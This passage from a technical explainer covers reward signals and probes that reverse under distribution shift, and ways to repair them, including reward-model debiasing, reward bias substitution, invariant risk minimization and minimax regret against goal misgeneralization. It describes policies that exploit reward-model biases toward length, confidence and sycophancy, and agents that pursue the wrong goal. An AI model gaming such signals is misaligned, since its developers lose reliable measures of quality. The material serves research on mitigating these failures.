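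Baselines also help interpret scores that fall without reversing. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for a quantity that the calculation requires. On shifted data, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the maximum that could be explained from the model's inputs also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the simple baseline rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the gap between baseline and maximum on the original data and 82% on the shifted data. Its score fell because the shifted data contained less information, and the probe itself worked as well as before.

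### How large a change would flip the sign?

Sometimes a decision is due before labels from the new setting arrive, for example when quality is judged by how a patient is doing a year later. In that case, a sensitivity analysis can show how much the old relation would have to change before the conclusion reversed. Hsiao and colleagues compare this to working out how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a study's conclusion.

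They write the effect in the new study as

Δ = E[μ₁(*S*₁)] − E[μ₀(*S*₀)],

where *S*₁ and *S*₀ are the surrogate values with and without treatment, and each μ gives the expected outcome at a given surrogate value. The new study doesn't supply the curves, so, as described earlier, they compute Δ for many altered versions of the old ones. The resilience probability is high when many of the altered curves make Δ negative, so, despite the name, a high value is bad news. The resilience bound is a pessimistic value of Δ from the same simulations, and the resilience set contains the altered curves for which that bound stays above a chosen threshold.

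A simpler version needs no simulation. Suppose each extra point of reward went with 0.5 points of quality under both the old and the updated model, and the update raises the average reward by 1. The predicted gain in quality is 0.5. If the average quality at any given reward could be up to ε above or below the prediction for each model, the gain is at least 0.5 − 2ε, which is positive as long as ε is below 0.25.

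The kind of change matters too. If graders become stricter with both models by the same amount, the gain doesn't change. If each extra unit of reward corresponds to a smaller increase in quality under both models, the update does harm only once the slope is negative. If only the updated model's answers get worse at a given reward, a drop in quality of more than 0.5 makes the update harmful. This last case violates the condition in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* that treated patients do better at the same surrogate value. A developer can compare these limits with how far the curves moved in earlier updates that people graded. If one of those updates moved a curve by 0.6, the prediction of a gain is fragile.

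Liu and colleagues use a worst case instead of a distribution. Let *D* be a patient's change in outcome and *d* the change in a surrogate. They measure the value of predicting *D* by β*d* as

E[*D*²] − E[(*D* − β*d*)²].

Ignoring the surrogate (β = 0) has a value of zero, and a negative value means that using the surrogate is worse than ignoring it. Because no patient is both treated and untreated, the data allow many ways of pairing treated and untreated outcomes. The method picks the β that does best under the worst pairing, and β shrinks towards zero when the surrogate and the outcome might move in opposite directions. However, the method assumes that patients with the same baseline characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. It therefore guards against the unknown pairing but not against concept shift, which Hsiao and colleagues' simulations address.

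### An order for the checks

The cheap checks come first, because some of them make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Rerun the signal on its original test data.** If it now scores below 50% there, the new inputs aren't the cause. Someone may have swapped the labels, or further training may have changed the signal.
2. **Draw the selection diagram.** If every difference points into a measured property of the prompts, old labels with new weights may give the answer. If a difference might point into the target, only new labels will.
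3. **Grade about 200 random pairs from the new data.** An accuracy clearly above 50% rules out an overall reversal. One clearly below 50% indicates a reversal on these data. A result near 50% could mean an uninformative signal or two groups that cancel out.
4. **Split the results by groups chosen in advance.** If one group is far below 50% and new cases from it confirm the result, the signal has reversed for that group only.
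5. **Run a crossed test set.** High accuracy where shortcut and target agree, and low accuracy where they disagree, identifies the shortcut. If accuracy is low in both, the cause is something that the set doesn't vary.
6. **For a probe, add a wording-only baseline and a frozen copy of the old probe.** If the baseline falls just as far, the score reveals nothing about the model's internals. If only the refitted probe reverses, the fitting procedure is the more likely cause.
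7. **Before training on the signal, grade the old and new models' answers to the same prompts.** Where the outcome takes too long to measure, use a sensitivity analysis. If a change no larger than those in past updates would flip the sign, a higher score is not a good enough reason to release the new model.

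## What keeps the sign of a signal correct, and what does it cost?

After using a crossed test set to identify the shortcut behind a reversal, a developer can try to remove the shortcut from the data or from the trained signal. These repairs rely on the strongest assumptions, because someone has to name the shortcut or have a benchmark that exposes it. Other safeguards need only several datasets in which the shortcut behaves differently, a set of shifts to prepare for, or a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

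### Breaking the shortcut in the data

Suppose, as before, that the longer response wins 63 of 100 training pairs. A reward model that detects only length then scores the longer response 0.53 points higher. Flipping the labels of 13 pairs that the longer response won makes the count 50–50 and brings the length weight to zero, but those 13 labels are now wrong about quality. Adding 26 new pairs in which a better, shorter response wins also brings the weight to zero, without any false labels. Adding 50 such pairs makes the weight negative, because the longer response then wins only 63 of 150 pairs and the model scores it 0.32 points lower than the shorter one (ln(63/87) = −0.32).

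Developers usually make the new pairs, called counterfactual pairs, by having a language model pad the worse response until it is longer than the better one. The label stays the same because the content hasn't improved. Another method pairs two versions of an answer that differ only in the shortcut and labels them a tie. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that, in a log-linear model, such ties reduce reliance on spurious features without impairing what the model learns about the real ones.

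A third recipe, robust reward model training (RRM), pairs each prompt with responses written for other prompts and counts the off-topic response as the loser, whatever its style. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that RRM's guarantee holds only under that labeling rule and an assumed causal graph.

The gains so far are modest. Liu, Miao and colleagues fine-tuned five already trained reward models in both ways as baselines for their own method. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, RRM-style data raised mean accuracy from 52.5% to 56.7%. Counterfactual pairs raised the mean to 54.5% but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for one model, InternLM2-7B. Training from scratch on such data might do better. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who measured reward models' bias toward lists and jargon, also fine-tuned on counterfactual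 pairs, which reduced average disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Jayabahu applied the same idea when he fitted a probe on both ally and rival rounds, and it worked almost perfectly. But he knew the correct label for every round and which two properties he had to separate. Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts for preference data.

### Removing the shortcut from a trained reward model

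Correcting a finished reward model takes less compute than retraining it. The crudest correction for length subtracts a fixed penalty for each character, such as 0.001 points. Another method uses locally weighted regression to estimate the average score of responses of about the same length, then subtracts that average.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared both with a correction inside the network. On 500 examples, they looked for the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. When the reward model scores a response, their method sets these neurons, under 2% of the total, to their median activations. In causal terms, it fixes mediators between the response and its score.

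The table gives RM-Bench accuracy before and after several corrections. In easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. FsfairX and GRM are reward models with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, respectively. The methods in the last three rows are explained below.

| Correction | Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | FsfairX | 88.4% → 82.4% | 49.8% → 59.6% |
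| Locally weighted regression | FsfairX | 88.4% → 59.6% | 49.8% → 80.1% |
| Fixed neurons | FsfairX | 88.4% → 89.0% | 49.8% → 49.0% |
| Fixed neurons | GRM | 86.7% → 86.2% | 45.7% → 47.6% |
| BiasReducer | Mean of five | not reported | 52.5% → 60.8% |
| Susceptibilities, 3 targets | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 73.6% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Susceptibilities, 15 targets | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 82.0% | 42.4% → 52.6% |

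Fixing neurons avoids the trade-off between easy and hard pairs mainly because it changes very little. Both reward models still score below 50% on hard pairs.

Locally weighted regression overcorrects. FsfairX now does better when the correct answer is the plainer one, and its accuracy over all pairs stays at 71.3%. Whether the correction helps depends on *m*, the share of pairs in which the more elaborate answer is correct. On pairs that differ in style, FsfairX's accuracy is 49.8 + 38.6*m* percent without the correction and 80.1 − 20.4*m* percent with it. The two are equal when *m* is 51%. At 60%, which is typical of how often the longer response wins in preference data, the correction lowers accuracy by about five points. At 20%, it raises accuracy by 18 points. It also raises the lowest possible accuracy, across all values of *m*, from 49.8% to 59.6%.

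BiasReducer, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues, edits only the scalar head, the weights *w* that turn the activations *h* into a score. A small auxiliary network learns to read seven attributes from *h*, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. Let *C* be the covariance between *h* and the reading for one attribute. The edit replaces *w* with

*w* − λ · (*w* · *C*)/(*C* · *C*) · *C*.

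The covariance between the edited score and the attribute is then (1 − λ) times its original value, so it is zero at λ = 1 and has the opposite sign above 1. For each attribute, the researchers choose the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two points. On new data, the method uses the responses and their scores, but no labels, to select which edits to apply.

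The mean on hard pairs rose by 8.3 points to 60.8%, but much of that final figure comes from safety questions, which were not a problem before the edits. After the edits, the five models averaged 44.8% in chat, 43.7% in code and 48.0% in mathematics. Of the 15 combinations of model and non-safety domain, 13 scored below 50% before the edits and ten did afterwards. The method therefore made most of these reversals milder but did not remove them.

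The largest gains came on 1,000 human votes that went against style, where mean accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. This test can't detect overshooting, because the shorter response won every vote and a model that always picked it would score 100%. For the reward model Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers' procedure set the strength of the length edit to at least 1.5, which more than cancels the original relation. A single edit chosen this way gained 16.4 points on these votes, versus 4.0 with every strength fixed at 1. The researchers don't report accuracy on easy pairs, where overshooting would show.

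Training results are more reassuring. Qwen3-4B trained against the edited RM-Mistral-7B wrote responses averaging 285 words instead of 331, and an independent judge rated their quality 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. A Llama policy also wrote shorter responses, with no change in quality.

The susceptibility method of Wang and colleagues reweights the existing training pairs. The researchers sample many slightly altered versions of the trained reward model and compute, across these versions, the covariance between the loss on each training pair and the loss on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. If a training pair's loss tends to be low when the hard-pair loss is low, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on hard pairs. They then solve for weights that would lower the hard-pair loss and raise the easy-pair loss, and retrain. They swap the labels on pairs whose weights come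 out negative, which make up 5.3% of the data.

The target sets a higher loss on easy pairs, so the 14-point drop in accuracy there is intended. The benefit varied by domain. In chat, easy accuracy fell from 90.5% and hard accuracy rose from 29.9%, both to about 66%, so style no longer determined the outcome. In code, hard accuracy stayed at 29%, and in mathematics it rose only from 21% to 35%.

The correction also reduced accuracy on easy pairs about harmless requests that sound alarming, from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was rejected in favour of an answer more than twice as long. These pairs teach a reward model not to favour needless refusals, but the method treated them as examples of length bias. It gave them an average weight of 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27% of them. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced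 the drop in accuracy from 44 points to 13 and kept the full gain on hard pairs.

A finer target, with separate losses for five kinds of question, avoided the collapse but gained less on hard pairs. It also lowered the score on RewardBench 2, an independent benchmark, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. Computing the covariances took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The resulting weights worked about as well for smaller and larger Gemma models, but gained only 2.8 points on hard pairs with Llama 3.1 8B. RM-Bench was used both to define the target and to measure the gains, so the gains may be smaller on other tests of style.

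### Reward bias substitution

A repaired reward model can pass every test and still produce a worse policy. In one form of this problem, which Lamparth and colleagues call "reward bias substitution", a developer removes one bias from the reward, and training then makes the policy worse on another bias.

They use the idealised training described earlier, with optimisation strength 1/β, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The developer has a list of measurable features, such as length and confidence, none of which duplicates the others. Some are spurious, meaning true quality doesn't depend on them once the prompt and the other features are fixed. The correction estimates how much the reward depends on one spurious feature, using regression on a fixed set of test data (the audit distribution), and reduces that dependence.

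Comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original gives four outcomes of interest. If quality rises and no other spurious feature changes, the correction has succeeded. If quality rises but another spurious feature also changes, the success is contaminated. If quality doesn't rise and another spurious feature changes, the correction has replaced one bias with another. If quality falls and nothing else changes, it was an overcorrection.

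By the theorem, no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish these four, even if it uses the original reward, the corrected reward, every feature and the true quality of every audited response. The proof holds all of these fixed and varies only the policy from which training starts.

This can happen in a small example adapted from the paper, where the reward is length + confidence + quality, the correction removes the length term, and β is 1. Among the starting policy's responses, the three features have a joint normal distribution, each with variance 1. Idealised training then shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average of any other feature by minus its covariance with length.

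| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The covariances depend on the starting policy. A benchmark made of responses from elsewhere is the same in all four rows, so every score on it is also the same. New labels would have resolved the case of the students and the technicians, but here even perfect labels don't help, because they are attached to the benchmark's responses rather than the starting policy's.

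Longer answers from this policy tend to be less confident, so rewarding length had been holding confidence down. In this example, confidence would rise by the same 0.5 even if the reward gave confidence no weight. The word "substitution" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the policy looks for a new weakness once the old one has gone.

The theorem shows that these cases exist but doesn't show how often they occur, and it depends on auditing responses that don't come from the starting policy. In the example, a developer who graded a sample of the starting policy's own responses could measure both covariances and predict the outcome. This works because the covariances of a bell curve stay the same during idealised training. The covariances changed in Gans's three-output example, so in general a developer also needs responses from the optimised policies.

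Lamparth and colleagues prove that such responses are enough to identify which of the four outcomes occurred, by comparing the average quality and the average level of each listed feature between the policy trained on the original reward and the policy trained on the corrected one. This second theorem is nearly true by definition, since those averages define the four outcomes. It is useful as a checklist, though a clean result covers only the listed features. The researchers recommend running best-of-*N* selection or a short period of reinforcement learning from at least two different starting policies, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. They also recommend reporting the size of the scores before and after the correction, because doubling every score leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β.

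They produced a substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against one of Skywork's newer reward models and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs for each penalty.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
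| Correct answers, TriviaQA (open-ended) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tracked only that and response length would have reported a success. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, which suggests the penalty caused the changes. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the wrong answers, because shorter responses may leave less room to work out a fact. In that case, much of the damage is overcorrection, accompanied by a small rise in confidence.

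Locally weighted regression had a similar problem in a retest on five reward models. Across all responses to one set of prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, which is what best-of-*N* selection compares, four of the five models then had negative correlations, three of them stronger than before the correction. The pooled figure did not show this reversal, as in Simpson's paradox. On school mathematics problems, all five models had positive correlations after the correction.

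In a survey of 30 published works on correcting preference learning, none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve of them showed that the optimised policy had improved but didn't report whether other biases had grown.

### Learning only what holds everywhere

The corrections described so far require someone to identify the spurious feature. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method, IRM, that tries to infer which features are spurious from several training datasets, called environments. IRM keeps a feature only if its relation to the label is the same in every environment.

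Their test case was Colored MNIST. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but they gave a random 25% of images the wrong label, so even a classifier that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. A classifier that uses only colour scores 85% in training and 10% in the test.

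The two training environments disagree about how much colour is worth. Its log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in one and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other. For shape, they are ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both. Only a classifier based on shape can therefore have the right confidence in both environments at once. The practical version of IRM minimises

Σ [*R*ₑ(*f*) + λ · (d*R*ₑ(*k*·*f*)/d*k* at *k* = 1)²],

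where the sum runs over environments, *R*ₑ is the loss in environment *e* and *f* is the classifier's score. The squared term is zero when multiplying all the scores by some other number *k* wouldn't improve the fit in that environment.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on uncoloured digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

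IRM turned a strong reversal into a useful classifier, at a cost of about 17 points on data like the training data.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, for linear classifiers in its model, IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, some classifier that uses the spurious features meets IRM's condition in every training environment and has a lower loss than the truly invariant one, so IRM selects it. Colored MNIST has enough environments, with two for one spurious feature, but text has far more possible shortcuts than there are datasets to serve as environments. The paper also constructs a nonlinear classifier that nearly satisfies IRM's condition on the training environments but behaves like an ordinary classifier on test data that differ enough from them, which is where IRM is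 meant to help.

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), IRM's advantage over ordinary training on Colored MNIST depended on having labels from the shifted data. With tuning only on training environments, IRM scored 52.0% and ordinary training 51.5%, averaged over each choice of test environment. Tuning on data from the test environment raised the scores to 67.7% and 57.8%, but a developer with those labels could detect the reversal directly. Across the full set of benchmarks, no method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than a point.

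So IRM is more a clear statement of the goal than a dependable way to reach it. It can also fail for reward models, because if every group of annotators favours long answers to the same degree, IRM treats length as invariant and keeps it.

### Planning for the worst case

A developer who can't learn which relation will hold can choose whatever does best under the least favourable one. The robust surrogate method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, does this for medical trials. With *D* as a patient's change in outcome and *d* as the change in the surrogate, their measure of the value of predicting *D* by β*d* expands to

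2β·E[*Dd*] − β²·E[*d*²].

Suppose E[*d*²] is 1 and the data are consistent with any E[*Dd*] from 0.2 to 0.8. Using the midpoint, β = 0.5, could give a value of −0.05, which means worse predictions than ignoring the surrogate. The cautious choice, β = 0.2, guarantees at least 0.04. If E[*Dd*] is really 0.8, that choice achieves 0.28 when 0.64 was possible. If the range extends below zero, to −0.1 for example, every β other than zero could make predictions worse, so the method ignores the surrogate. The method therefore avoids acting on a reversed sign, but it gives up most of the surrogate's benefit when the sign is correct.

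Minimax regret applies similar reasoning to training an agent. An agent's regret in an environment is the best achievable reward minus the reward it gets, and minimax regret training tries to make the largest regret across environments as small as possible. Suppose a maze has cheese in one corner in 99% of training layouts and somewhere else in the rest. An agent that always runs to the corner gets an average reward of 0.99. One that looks for the cheese, and fails 2% of the time, averages 0.98. Training on average reward favours the first agent, but minimax regret favours the second, because its worst regret is 0.02 and the first agent's is 1.

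Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a formal version of this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They prove that approximately maximising average reward can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal, while approximately minimising worst-case regret can't. In grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the minimax regret policy.

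Both methods protect only against shifts within the set someone specified. If every training layout has the cheese in the corner, the agent that always runs there has zero regret, so minimising the worst regret favours it too. Regret also has to be calculated from the true reward, because a reversed reward model would assign high regret to the agent that behaves well. Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty has a similar limit, because its guarantee depends on a correlation measured on the base policy.

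### Deferring instead of negating

The least demanding safeguard is to use the signal only on inputs similar to those it was validated on. A developer measures how far each new input lies from the validation data, for example by comparing activations, and sends distant inputs to a person or a slower model. Some ordinary inputs will also be sent on unnecessarily, and the distance threshold determines how many. If 95% of validation inputs fall within the threshold, the system will defer 5% of ordinary inputs.

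A different safeguard is to defer only when the score is close to the decision threshold, as in the Gemini cascade of Kramár and colleagues. This helps with weak signals, whose errors tend to have middling scores. But if a signal is reversed, the cases it gets most wrong can have the most extreme scores, so they are not deferred.

Negating a signal that tests show is wrong more often than right can make it less accurate on other inputs, though it looks cheaper than paying reviewers. Negating the reward model that Wang and colleagues started from would raise its accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 42.4% to 57.6%, but lower it from 70.6% to 29.4% on normal pairs and from 87.6% to 12.4% on easy ones. This is because negation reverses what the model had learned about both quality and style.

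Negating the signal only on unfamiliar inputs is safer in principle, but it depends on recognising those inputs accurately. Suppose a signal is right in 85% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and 10% of cases are unfamiliar. A detector catches 80% of the unfamiliar cases and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. Reviewers are right 95% of the time.

| Policy | Cases decided correctly |
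|---|---|
| Use the signal everywhere | 79.5% |
| Negate it everywhere | 20.5% |
| Negate it on flagged cases | 79.6% |
| Send flagged cases to reviewers | 85.2% |

Negating the signal on flagged cases gains almost nothing, even though the signal is reversed on most of them. More than a third are familiar cases that the signal would mostly have got right, and the errors introduced there cancel nearly all the gains on the rest. Sending all the flagged cases to reviewers works because a reviewer doesn't need to know which kind of case it is, but it means reviewing one case in eight.

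A developer with enough labels from the new setting can do better than either by refitting the signal there, as DIAL does when it learns the direction of an agent's uncertainty for each task. Without labels, deferral would miss the same cases as every other check on inputs, including the technicians in a hurry.
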